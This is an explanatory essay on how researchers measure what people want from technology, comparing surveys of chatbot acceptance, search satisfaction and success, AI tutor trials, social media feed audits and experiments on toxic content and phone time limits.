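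Studies that do test a direct effect of pleasure, or hedonic motivation, often find one. In *Generative artificial intelligence adoption among Generation Z students in Turkish higher education*, hedonic motivation was the strongest predictor of intention, with a path coefficient of 0.32, ahead of usefulness and habit. Conrad and Nuebel surveyed 506 German pupils for *Learners’ Acceptance of ChatGPT in School* and found that all three strongly predicted intention. Yıldırım-Samuk and Altay (2026), in *Exploring graduate students’ acceptance and use of generative AI*, found that habit and intention were the strongest predictors of actual use.

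The strength of the factors that predict chatbot use varies between studies. *Generative AI Acceptance in Higher Education* (2026) pooled results from surveys published that year and found an average path coefficient of 0.33 from usefulness to intention, but the average was 0.27 in Chinese samples and 0.37 elsewhere. For four of the six relationships examined, results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find no effect.

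### One hour of use, several possible causes

Suppose three people each spend an hour on a computer. An accountant reconciles invoices in a spreadsheet because they are due on Friday. A teenager plays a game. A man who lives alone asks a chatbot to improve a job application, then stays to talk about his day. We can reasonably guess why people use the spreadsheet and the game, but the hour with the chatbot could be mostly work, mostly company or a habit of opening it after dinner.

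Even knowing how strongly each cause affects use would not be enough. Take the effects on use of the word processor, 0.43 for usefulness and 0.10 for enjoyment, and suppose that use rises by 0.2 standard deviations. If nothing else has changed, then

$$0.43\,\Delta U + 0.10\,\Delta E = 0.2,$$

where $\Delta U$ and $\Delta E$ are the changes in usefulness and enjoyment, also in standard deviations. The program may have become about 0.47 standard deviations more useful, or 2 standard deviations more enjoyable, or both may have risen by less. It may even have become less enjoyable, if usefulness rose enough to make up for it. One observed number can't settle two unknowns, and with a chatbot the weights are uncertain too.

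A chatbot company could learn more by giving one random group of users a less friendly version and another a friendly version that makes more mistakes, then comparing how much each group's use falls. It would also need a group with both changes, because usefulness and enjoyment may reinforce each other, as they did in the 1992 studies. If use falls more with the less friendly version than with the less accurate one, users probably spent many of the lost hours there for companionship.

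This would still leave out people who have no choice about using a system. UTAUT2 does not consider whether use is voluntary, since consumers choose whether to use the mobile internet. But the accountant may use the spreadsheet because the firm requires it.

### Weaknesses of the surveys

Many of these studies explain what people intend to do rather than what they do. Brereton, Kitchenham and colleagues (2010), in *Does the technology acceptance model predict actual use?*, point out that researchers usually validate the model against intention. Intention correlated with use at 0.63 in the word-processing study and at 0.42 in Hong Kong, so it explained 40% and 18% of the variation in use. A model that explains 74% of the variation in intention may therefore explain much less of the variation in use.

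When researchers measure use at all, they often just ask people about it. Yousafzai, Foxall and Pallister (2007), in *Technology acceptance*, question whether this reliance on intentions and self-reports is justified. *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* instead measured people's actual use of an email system. Companies' logs record plenty of use, but not what users believe about the system. Linking survey answers to the same people's logs would help both researchers and companies.

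Answers to one survey can also correlate because they share a method, like the schoolchildren's ratings of courtesy and honesty. Suppose that general goodwill towards a product accounts for a share $m$ of the variation in people's answers to two questions, and that the beliefs the questions are meant to measure correlate at $\rho$. If goodwill is unrelated to those beliefs, the answers will correlate at

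$$m + (1 - m)\,\rho.$$

With $m$ = 0.2 and $\rho$ = 0.4, the answers correlate at 0.52, just as pleasure and intention do in the pooled ChatGPT studies. If the beliefs were unrelated, the answers would still correlate at 0.2.

Venkatesh and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by waiting four months before asking about use, so that a passing mood could not affect both sets of answers. They also took one of the smallest correlations in their data (0.02) as an estimate of how much the shared method contributed to the others. Subtracting it made no significant difference. This is reassuring about careless answering, but less so about bias from liking the product. Someone who loves their phone may rate it as useful, fun and good value without giving their age or gender any differently, so the smallest correlations in a survey can miss that kind of bias. A four-month gap also doesn't remove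 an affection that lasts for years. Venkatesh and colleagues recommend objective measures of use and experiments that change the predictors.

Perceived usefulness is also a belief about performance, so it can differ from measured performance. A student may rate a chatbot as very useful because it finishes essays in minutes, even if they learn less. Enjoyment can widen the gap. Agarwal and Karahanna thought that people absorbed in the Web might call it useful to justify the time they spent on it, and in the pooled ChatGPT data, the path coefficient from hedonic motivation to perceived usefulness was 0.26. Some of what people report as usefulness may therefore be pleasure, so a company has to check people's work to find out whether its chatbot helps them with it.

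## Can people succeed at a task and be dissatisfied, or fail and be satisfied?

Researchers who evaluate search engines have long had to separate success from satisfaction, because a person can find exactly what they wanted and still be dissatisfied with the search. Their studies use four measures, and it matters who judges each one.

| Measure | What it means | Who usually judges it |
|---|---|---|
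| Relevance | How well a page fits a query | Hired assessors, who may not know why the searcher asked |
| Task success | Whether the search met the person's need | The searcher, or someone who has the right answer |
| Effort | What the search cost in queries, reading and time | Nobody needs to; researchers estimate it from the log |
| Searcher satisfaction | How good the search was in the searcher's opinion | The searcher, or hired raters who retrace the session |

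Definitions of satisfaction differ. *Predicting Searcher Frustration* (Feild, Allan and Jones, 2010) defines it as the fulfilment of a person's information need, which makes it almost the same as success. *Understanding and Predicting Graded Search Satisfaction* (Jiang, Hassan Awadallah and colleagues, 2015) defines it as the searcher's subjective view of the value of the system and its results. The second definition is more useful here because it allows people to be wrong about whether they succeeded.

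Suppose someone wants to know when the last train home leaves on Sunday, and the right answer is 22:40.

| | Satisfied | Dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | Sees 22:40 on the first page they open | Finds 22:40 after eight queries and three out-of-date timetables |
| Failed | Reads 23:10 on an old timetable and happily closes the laptop | Gives up after ten minutes |

The searcher who believes 23:10 is the hardest to detect. If a survey appears straight away, they will say that they succeeded and give the search full marks. They would give a very different rating on Sunday night, on an empty platform, but the survey is over by then. Asking people whether they succeeded therefore has the same weakness as asking whether software is useful, and somebody has to check the timetable. (There is also a more harmless way to fail and be satisfied. Someone looks for the train, gets interested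 in a history of the railway and forgets the question.)

### How closely does satisfaction follow relevance?

Relevance is a convenient measure for a search company because it can reuse assessors' judgments of a page. Huffman and Hochster (2007), in *How well does result relevance predict session satisfaction?*, tested whether relevance could stand in for satisfaction with a whole session. Raters at Google judged how satisfying each session was, and a second group rated the first three results for relevance. According to *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013), the correlation between relevance and satisfaction was 0.73, so relevance explained about 53% of the variation in satisfaction.

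A blog post, *Predicting satisfaction with search* (2008), describes Huffman and Hochster's final model. It used results for only the first query in the session, gave more weight to the top result when the person wanted a particular website, and improved slightly when it counted the pages viewed. According to the post, they had not tried using the last query. That would be worth testing, since people in the cold-water experiment gave so much weight to how an episode ended.

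Most other studies have not found such a strong relationship. One possible reason for the difference is that hired raters supplied both measures in this study. A rater who retraces somebody else's session can see whether the results were good, but doesn't know that the searcher was late for work or had already tried two other websites.

Jiang and colleagues looked at effort as well. They took 476 sessions from Bing's logs, leaving out any with only one query. Three crowd workers went through each session, rated it for satisfaction from 1 to 5, and rated the results of each query from 0 (not useful) to 2 (very useful). The outcome of a session was the sum of its query ratings, and its effort was the number of queries, $n$. Outcome correlated with satisfaction at only 0.27, and effort at −0.24. But the outcome per query,

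$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{gain}(q_i),$$

correlated with satisfaction at 0.77.

For example, someone who makes two queries with very useful results gets a total outcome of 4, or 2 per query, while someone who makes eight mostly useless queries can also reach 4, but only 0.5 per query. Jiang and colleagues conclude that satisfaction is best explained by what a search yields relative to the effort it takes. This is plausible, and would explain the dissatisfied person who found the right train.

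The 0.77 correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, though. The outcome per query is just the average of the query ratings, and the same people also rated the session, which may account for part of the correlation. A better test would have the searchers rate their satisfaction and a separate group rate the queries.

Extra effort can also hide a difference between systems. In an experiment by Turpin and Hersh, 24 people answered factual questions with two search systems, one of which ranked results clearly better. Their satisfaction with the two did not differ significantly, but they entered more queries and read more documents with the worse one, so they may have made up for its faults by working harder.

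### Skill and expectations

Al-Maskari and Sanderson (2010), in *A review of factors influencing user satisfaction in information retrieval*, conclude that satisfaction depends on how effective the system and the searcher are, how much effort the search takes, and the searcher's characteristics and expectations. They still support using satisfaction to judge a system. But if a rating depends on all these factors, two people can give the same rating to very different results.

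*The Effect of User Characteristics on Search Effectiveness in Information Retrieval* reports an experiment in which some students did better at a search task but may have been no more satisfied. At the University of Sheffield, 56 students each searched for documents on eight topics, such as drugs for Alzheimer's disease. They had seven minutes per topic to save as many relevant documents as they could, and then rated their satisfaction on a four-point scale. Students with more than seven years of online searching experience found an average of 5.2 relevant documents per topic, and the others found 4.2, but the two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction (p = 0.48). Students who did well on tests of perceptual speed found their first relevant document in 1.71 minutes, compared with 2.19 for the rest, and satisfaction again did not differ significantly (p = 0.77).

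Expectations could explain this. An experienced searcher who finds five documents may have hoped for seven, while a beginner who finds four may be pleasantly surprised. Al-Maskari and Sanderson say the groups were equally satisfied, but the p-values can't establish that. Such a coarse scale could easily miss a small difference. The difference in documents found is also less certain than its p-value of 0.023 suggests, because the calculation treats 448 searches as independent when they came from only 56 people.

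### Frustration on the way to an answer

Feild and colleagues studied people who succeed at a task but find it frustrating. In October 2009, 30 people at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, mostly graduates in computer science or engineering, attempted about seven search tasks each. The tasks were deliberately difficult. One was to name three bridges that had collapsed in the United States since 2007. After each query, people rated their frustration with the task so far from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). At the end of each task, they rated their success, also out of 5.

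| Success rating | Some frustration | No frustration | Total tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 46 | 85 | 131 |
| 1 to 3 | 72 | 8 | 80 |

People reported some frustration in 90% of the tasks they didn't complete successfully, but also in 35% of those they did. The usual causes were off-topic or overly general results, more effort than expected, and answers that people couldn't confirm or that didn't seem to exist.

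The eight unsuccessful tasks without frustration may not all be cases of people failing and being satisfied. Feild and colleagues counted every rating below 4 as a failure, so some people may have thought they had done fairly well. The study also relied on people's own ratings of success, so it can't identify anyone who was happy with a wrong answer. Someone who confidently named a bridge that was still standing would be counted as successful, in the top row.

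A model with five simple features, including the length of the latest query and the time spent on the task so far, correctly predicted whether searchers were frustrated for 75% of queries from ten people it had not seen before. Predicting frustration whenever a person clicked on nothing was right 57% of the time. A model based on a camera that watched people's faces and pressure sensors in the mouse and chair was right 45% of the time, about the same as always guessing that people were frustrated. The five features came from a browser plug-in, so a search engine might not be able to reproduce the result from its own logs.

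### Can actions show success?

Hassan, Jones and Klinkner (2010), in *Beyond DCG*, tried to predict success from the order of people's actions. (DCG, or discounted cumulative gain, is a standard score for the relevance of a list of results.) They treated a search as a chain of steps, such as a query, a click on a result, another query and the end. Their method works as follows:

1. Take searches already known to have succeeded, and count how often each kind of action follows each other kind. If half of all clicks on a result come just before the end of a search, the probability of that step is 0.5.
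2. Do the same for searches known to have failed.
3. For a new search, multiply the probabilities of its steps under each set of figures, and compare the two products.

In practice they added logarithms instead of multiplying, and a fuller version of the model also considered how long each step took. For a search with actions $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the score under each model is

$$\sum_{i=2}^{n} \log P(s_{i-1} \to s_i).$$

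Suppose that after a query, successful searchers click on a result 60% of the time and unsuccessful ones 40%. After a click, 50% of successful searchers stop, and 30% of unsuccessful ones do. The path "query, result, end" then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 under the success model and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 under the failure model, so the program would predict success. In the real data, the odds of clicking on a result right after a query were 1.8 times as high in successful searches as in unsuccessful ones. The odds of typing another query at that point were half as high in successful searches, and the odds of stopping were a tenth as high.

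The model predicted success with 82% accuracy, better than models based on relevance. That figure is hard to judge because, as Jiang and colleagues note, only about 20% of sessions in earlier studies of this kind were unsatisfactory. With data like that, always guessing "satisfied" would be right about 80% of the time. *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* also gives an accuracy of 80% for predicting success from the relevance of the top three results, so behaviour may add only a little.

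The person who wrongly believed that the last train left at 23:10 typed a query, read one result and stopped, which is one of the most typical paths for a successful search. Someone who found the correct time would have taken the same steps. The model can learn to tell the two searches apart only if whoever labels them knows the right answer, and even then the order of actions is the same in both.

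Stopping straight after a query is also ambiguous. It is one of the most typical unsuccessful paths in *Beyond DCG*, but Castillo, Gionis and colleagues (2010) point out in *When no clicks are good news* that people click less when the results page itself satisfies them, for instance by displaying the answer. AI-written answers at the top of the page extend this to many more questions. If the page shows a train time, someone who reads the right time, someone who believes a wrong one and someone who gives up may all leave a log with one query and no clicks. The person with the wrong time may also have less chance to notice the mistake than someone comparing several timetables, though that depends on whether the answer includes links and whether people follow them.

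### Rating an assistant after the task

Success should be easier to observe when an assistant guides people through a task, because the log records each step. Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution*, studied 30,000 conversations with an assistant that helped users of Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, with recipes and do-it-yourself jobs. Users could rate each conversation from 1 to 5 at the end, and they rated just over 5,000. The average rating was 3.44, with many ratings at the two extremes.

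People who finished a task gave an average of 4.17. Those who started one, whether or not they finished it, gave 3.84, and those who never started one gave 3.05. Success and satisfaction therefore tended to go together. But when Ferreira and colleagues examined 39 features of the conversations, none was strongly correlated with the ratings:

| Feature of the conversation | Correlation with rating |
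|---|---|
| How far the user progressed through the task | 0.26 |
| Starting or completing a task | 0.24 |
| More turns spent on the greeting | −0.16 |
| Longer messages from the user | −0.14 |
| More turns spent searching for a task | −0.08 |

These are rank correlations, which compare the order of conversations on two measures. Even the strongest explains only about 7% of the variation in satisfaction rankings. All 39 features together might predict ratings considerably better, but a company that used just one to measure satisfaction would often be wrong about individual users.

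Progress through the steps is only an indicator of success. Someone fixing a dripping tap could read to the last instruction without attempting the repair, or stop halfway because the tap had already stopped dripping. People who like the assistant may also keep going longer, so satisfaction could lead to progress as well as result from it. About five in six conversations had no rating, so the people who rated may not be typical.

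Ferreira and colleagues also asked three annotators to read 100 of the rated conversations and judge how satisfied each user had been. The annotators' ratings correlated with one another at 0.70 but with the users' own ratings at only 0.24. This is a reason to be careful with the search studies that used hired raters in place of searchers. Raters can agree because they notice the same things in a transcript, even if those things didn't matter to the user.

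When Ferreira and colleagues reduced the ratings to positive (3 to 5) or negative, the annotators and users agreed 61% of the time. The sample contained 20 conversations at each of the five ratings, so an annotator who called all 100 positive would have agreed with users 60% of the time. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.22, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, so the annotators had some idea of how users felt, but not much.

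Ferreira and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the annotators' stricter standards, because the annotators' ratings averaged 2.7 and the users' averaged 3.4. But this sample had equal numbers of each user rating, so the users' average must have been exactly 3.0. The 3.4 appears to be the average for all the rated conversations, so the annotators were probably only slightly stricter. Strictness alone also wouldn't explain the low correlation, because subtracting the same amount from every rating doesn't change the correlation.

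### Better exam results without happier students

A university trial measured success independently of what anyone thought of the AI. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), 42 instructors, mostly in applied science and mathematics, each designed AI tools for their own class, such as tutors that gave hints instead of answers, or simulated clients for students to interview. The trial ran over three semesters, with a total enrolment of 7,200 students. Li and colleagues randomly assigned classes to introduce the tools immediately or a term later, then compared how the two groups' results changed from earlier terms.

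They measured learning by exam scores, nearly always from supervised, in-person exams taken without AI. They measured engagement by whatever each class recorded, such as attendance, homework completion or time on the course website, and satisfaction by the universities' usual course evaluations. The table gives the estimated effects of the AI tools in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

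| Outcome | Analysis of individual students | Analysis of class averages |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 0.32 (0.06 to 0.59) | 0.26 (0.02 to 0.51) |
| Engagement | −0.07 (−0.35 to 0.20) | −0.05 (−0.27 to 0.16) |
| Satisfaction | −0.11 (−0.31 to 0.10) | −0.10 (−0.29 to 0.10) |

An improvement of 0.32 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile. The gain is substantial, although the interval also allows for a very small one. For this analysis, Li and colleagues left out ten class-terms in which students might have used AI during exams. They had not planned this exclusion, but it makes sense because a student who uses AI during an exam can score well without having learned much.

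The results do not rule out an effect of the tools on engagement or satisfaction. The interval for satisfaction runs from a fall of 0.31, almost as large as the estimated gain in learning, to a rise of 0.10. To show that satisfaction stayed practically the same, Li and colleagues would have had to choose a difference too small to matter, say 0.1 in either direction, and show that all the plausible effects were smaller than that. The usual test of this kind uses a 90% interval, which here runs from roughly −0.28 to 0.06, so satisfaction could have fallen by enough to matter.

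A more useful comparison is between the effects on learning and satisfaction. The two estimates differ by 0.32 − (−0.11) = 0.43. Their standard errors are 0.13 and 0.10, so if the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{0.13^2 + 0.10^2} \approx 0.16.$$

If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the difference is about 2.6 times its standard error, which is fairly good evidence that the tools improved learning more than satisfaction. The errors may not be independent, because the two analyses share many classes. The evidence is stronger if classes that happened to do better in exams also happened to be happier, and weaker if they happened to be less happy.

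The measures of engagement and satisfaction may also have missed real changes. Attendance doesn't measure how hard students think, and students who get help from a tutor outside class may have less need to attend. In course evaluations, students rate the course or the instructor, so a good AI tool might make little difference to a rating that also depends on the textbook and the time of the lecture.

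Students' opinions of the tools were much more favourable. In a separate survey at the end of the course, 16 times as many students said that the AI had improved their educational experience as said that it had made it worse. However, only 2,019 of the 4,898 students in classes with the tools responded, and those who liked the tools may have been more likely to respond. Their opinions are compatible with the course evaluations, because a student can be glad to have had the tools and still rate the course the same as they would have without them.

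## Do people approve, on reflection, of what holds their attention?

Considered approval requires the relevant information. The searcher who wrongly believed that the last train left at 23:10 was satisfied only because they didn't know the right time, and people can approve of an evening on an app for a similar reason. Considered approval also requires reflection, since people can enjoy an evening and still wish they didn't enjoy it, as with a guilty pleasure.

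In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt wrote about how people can disapprove of their own desires. A first-order desire is to do or have something, such as to watch another video. A second-order desire is about one's own desires, such as wishing that the next video weren't so tempting. Frankfurt cared most about which desire a person wants to act on, and compared three drug addicts who all take the drug. The unwilling addict hates the craving and wants to act on the desire to abstain instead. The willing addict is glad to have the craving. The third, called a wanton, doesn't care which desire he acts on.

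Viewers can differ in the same way even when their logs are identical. The tap owner resembles the unwilling addict, and the nurse who planned an hour of silly videos after a bad shift resembles the willing one. Others may never have considered whether they approve of what they watch, and may form an opinion only because a researcher asks.

Informed-preference accounts deal with missing facts. The economist John Harsanyi proposed in 1977 that a person's true preferences are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for choosing. Suppose someone wholeheartedly endorses the hour a day they spend on a health app, but the app's advice is wrong. Frankfurt would find no conflict among their desires, but Harsanyi would say they don't truly want to use the app.

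People don't always disapprove of their pleasures when they reflect on them. Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so we need some further reason to give it more weight. A reader may be ashamed of enjoying romance novels only because a teacher once sneered at the genre. If the reader thought about where the shame came from, they might well stop feeling ashamed and go on reading the novels.

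### Five ways to find out

Nobody knows all the relevant facts, so researchers have to settle for something less than fully considered approval. They have at least five ways to look for it:

| Method | What the person does | What it captures | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item-by-item stated preference | Says whether they want to see posts like this one | An opinion of one piece of content, while looking at it | Leaves out how much time the whole session took |
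| Later regret | Says afterwards whether they used the app too much | An opinion of a whole session or month | Depends on memory, and on the app's reputation |
| Paid commitment | Gives up money or access in order to use the app less later | A plan they care about enough to act on | Usually concerns the amount of use, not the content |
| Price for exposure | Names the pay they would need to look at such content | How much they mind seeing it | Also includes boredom and effort |
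| Survey of values | Rates principles such as caring or tradition | What they want to guide their life in general | May not apply to any particular post |

These methods can produce different results for the same evening. The tap owner might want more videos like each of the ones they watched and still regret spending 90 minutes on them. Paid commitment is the closest to Frankfurt's idea because the person takes steps to act on one desire rather than another. None of the five methods gives people much new information, so none comes close to Harsanyi's standard.

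### What people say about the posts they are shown

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) used the first method to audit Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, and registered their hypotheses in advance. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking by predicted engagement would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw all the tweets in random order and answered yes, no or indifferent when asked whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one.

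Users rated the tweets that Twitter's ranking had chosen only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent ones. On average 2.35 of the ten tweets were in both sets and so could not contribute to the difference. Among the remaining tweets, the gap was therefore about

$$\frac{0.06}{1 - 0.235} \approx 0.08,$$

which is still very small. For political tweets the result went the other way, and users rated Twitter's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that its ranking made people spend more time on the site than the most recent tweets did. If the extra time showed approval, we would expect users to say more clearly that they wanted these tweets.

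The answers don't reflect much deliberation, though. People went through about twenty tweets in a half-hour survey, which also asked how angry each tweet was and whether political ones were hostile to the other side. Those questions may have made people more critical of hostile tweets, which were more common among the tweets Twitter chose. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats.

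Milli and colleagues then explored ranking tweets by these answers instead. They scored each tweet 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no, and kept each user's ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. The new selection was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's, and its tweets made readers happier.

The ranking based on stated preferences was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It was less hostile because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Some people apparently approve of hostility toward the other side. A ranking that follows stated preferences could therefore show people less from those they disagree with.

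This drawback may be avoidable. With only three possible scores, many tweets tie, so the ranking can choose among them by another criterion without going against anyone's answers. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, the selection contained much less hostility and did not tilt further towards the reader's own side. They had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, half of them picked by the ranking they were testing. A platform could choose from thousands, perhaps including civil tweets from the other side.

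### Living with a different feed

Nobody used the re-ranked selection, so the audit can't show whether people would have liked it after a month. An experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds, comes closer. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes how researchers randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed the newest posts first. The third gave more weight to constructive posts and less to posts likely to be toxic (rude or hostile) and to people who post extremely often.

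People with this third feed saw less toxic content and less moral outrage than people with the engagement feed. After the election, they also reported enjoying Bluesky more. What people see can apparently change a lot without making a platform less pleasant, at least for Bluesky's mostly left-leaning users. But someone might enjoy the calmer feed and still object to having missed an argument that mattered to them. A better test of approval would have been to explain all three feeds at the end and let people choose which to keep.

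The engagement feed did not significantly change how much participants posted, liked or shared. Someone looking only at logs of these actions would therefore have had little sign that people were seeing different content or enjoyed one feed more than another.

### Values in general and posts in particular

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked people about their values instead of about posts. They studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in September and October 2024. The users completed a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security. A language model labelled the values that posts in their feeds expressed. The researchers then compared each user's ranking of the values with how often each value appeared in posts from accounts the user followed, and with how strongly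 X's "For You" feed promoted posts that expressed it.

The comparison uses a rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is 19 and $d_i$ is the number of places between value $i$'s positions in the two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. We can also work backwards from $\rho$ to the typical gap, which is easier to picture:

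| Compared with the user's own ranking | Average correlation | Typical gap (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Values in posts from followed accounts | 0.302 | About 6.5 places |
| An unrelated ranking | 0 | About 7.7 places |
| Values that the feed promotes | −0.150 | About 8.3 places |

People follow accounts that roughly share their values, and X's ranking then favours posts that express other values. The ranking's effect is reliable but small. Because it selects from posts that already lean towards a user's values, the feed could still match those values better than chance.

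The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (a correlation of −0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041), and in a second study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive (0.037). Users in both parties also overestimated how well the feed matched their values, so those who are content with it may not be giving informed approval.

Users' own likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, while the correlations for replies were close to zero (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so Epstein and colleagues suspect that the ranking learns from replies people write to posts they object to. They haven't tested this, and the data on replies are limited. If replies made up 6.8% of the 961 actions they analysed, as they did of engagement overall, there were only about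 65. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* overstates the findings in reporting that people engage more with content they disagree with, since the figures for likes and reposts don't support this.

People may approve of seeing a post even when it conflicts with their values. Someone who cares deeply about nature may reply angrily to a plan to build on a local wood and be very glad to have seen it. To learn whether people want a feed that expresses their values, researchers can let them make one. In two experiments with 141 and 250 people, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found that users could set weights on different values and get feeds that reflected their choices. These feeds differed substantially from engagement-based feeds.

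Young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found feeds based on stated preferences more satisfying and more socially appropriate. The second judgement makes stated preferences weaker evidence of what people really want, because people may describe the feed they think they ought to want.

### Why trust clicks over answers?

This is one of three reasons to trust behaviour over survey answers. The second is that people can say yes to a thoughtful post in a survey without having to read it. The third is that overruling what somebody does every evening looks paternalistic, as the libertarian who defended cat videos complained. Anyone who accepts revealed preference will conclude that logged behaviour is a safer guide to what people want.

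Hiding toxic content reduced engagement in one experiment. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) had 742 people install a browser extension that recorded their activity on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For a random group, the extension also hid posts and comments that a program rated as toxic, about 7% of the total, for six weeks. An index of nine kinds of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations, and time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or about 9%.

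When toxic posts were hidden, clicks to open the comments under posts fell by 24% on Facebook and 13% on Twitter. Other users can't see these clicks. Visible actions such as likes and reposts showed no consistent change. Part of the fall in clicks occurred simply because people can't click on a hidden post, but hiding a post also prevents people from liking it. People seem more willing to look at toxic posts than to be seen endorsing them. Someone who defends behaviour as a measure of what people want could reasonably argue that the private clicks are the more accurate evidence.

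A click is a response to a post that is on the screen. Suppose that seeing a civil post is worth 0 to someone, seeing an insult and scrolling past is worth −3, and seeing the insult and reading the replies is worth −2, because it is a relief to find that others objected. The person will click every time because they do prefer reading the replies to scrolling past, yet they would rather never see the insult. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024), in *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, use this kind of reasoning to warn against treating a rise in engagement as a rise in welfare. The log records only what people choose once they have seen the post, so finding out whether they wanted to see it requires offering them that choice.

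### Naming a price

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a similar test in a second experiment, with 4,120 American adults. Participants practised for a possible job transcribing 100 social media posts. One of the practice posts was toxic for a random half and a milder version for the rest. In one pair of posts, the toxic version expressed hatred of Black people, and the milder one hatred of Mondays. In the other pair, the toxic version called someone a moron with an obscenity, and the milder one told them they were "very misguided".

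Participants could open the comments under the post, which earned them nothing and took time. They then named the lowest pay they would accept for the job, knowing that the lowest bidder would get it and be paid the second-lowest bid. Their own bid affected whether they got the job but not what it paid, so they had no reason to name anything but their true minimum.

| Effect of the toxic version | Hateful post | Obscene insult |
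|---|---|---|
| Share who opened the comments | Up 9.4 percentage points | Up 2.8 points (could be chance) |
| Pay they asked for | Up $0.62 | Up $0.03 (could be chance) |
| Entertainment rating out of 100 | 24, against 35 for the milder post | 39, against 34 for the milder post |

Over both pairs, toxicity raised the share of participants who opened the comments by 6.1 percentage points, and about 34% of all participants opened them. If more clicks meant that people wanted more of such content, they should have accepted less pay to read it. They asked for more pay to read the hateful post and found it less entertaining, which fits the example of the insult. But they found the obscene post slightly more entertaining and asked for about the same pay.

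The pay people asked for is weaker evidence than their clicks. The extra $0.62 is only about 5% of the average request, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about $0.03 to $1.21. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out an earlier pilot study, or when they counted only the roughly half of participants who answered every comprehension question correctly. For the obscene post, the interval runs from about −$0.55 to $0.61, so people might have accepted somewhat less pay. In a revised abstract from May 2026, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues mention the effect on engagement but no longer mention welfare.

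People in the browser experiment were also asked in a survey how much they would pay, or need to be paid, to use the extension for another month. Answers did not differ significantly between those who had gone without toxic posts and the others. But only about half of the participants responded, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference. It is still unclear whether people would give up much to avoid toxic posts.

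### Paying to be stopped

The evidence is stronger on how much time people spend. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements in 2020 and measured how long they used social media, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. They discuss the results again in a 2026 policy brief, also titled *Digital addiction*.

Looking back over three weeks, more than half of the participants said they had used their phones too much. About 40% said they would ideally have used them more than a fifth less, while about 42% wanted no change.

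A random group then got a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. A limit took effect the next day, and once the person reached it, the app was blocked and they usually couldn't override this straight away. Nobody had to use the tool or got paid for doing so, but 89% did. Their group used the apps for 22 minutes a day less than the control group, a drop of 16% that lasted for the whole 12 weeks. Participants were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. If it saved them 22 minutes a day, that comes to

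$$\frac{\$4.20}{21 \times 22/60 \text{ hours}} \approx \$0.55 \text{ per hour avoided}.$$

This isn't much money, but a person whose behaviour already matched their preferences should pay nothing, because they could close the app when they had had enough and a block could only get in their way. Paying for the block makes sense for someone who expects to want more time on the app tomorrow than they want themselves to spend, as a mild form of Frankfurt's unwilling addict would.

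Another part of the experiment shows less about approval. Allcott and colleagues paid some people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use, and they cut 56 minutes a day. These people may have approved of all the time they gave up but preferred the money.

Allcott and colleagues also used an economic model to estimate that people would use these apps 31% less, or 48 minutes less a day, if they had no trouble with self-control. Unlike the measured 16%, this estimate depends on the model's assumptions. It also implies that the average person would still choose to use the apps for about 107 minutes a day, so more than two-thirds of the use is time that people would have chosen in advance.

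The participants had volunteered for a study of phone use, so they may have been unusually interested in cutting down. The researchers also helped them set limits that matched their ideal use, and say that offering the tool alone would probably have had a smaller effect.

### How much of the objection survives?

The complaint that stated preferences are hypothetical is weak for time spent but much stronger for content. Many people say they use their phones too much, and most of those who got the tool accepted a real restriction that they could have avoided by doing nothing. But Twitter users gave up nothing when they said they didn't want certain political tweets, and the one experiment here that put a price on toxic posts found an uncertain effect for one post and none for the other.

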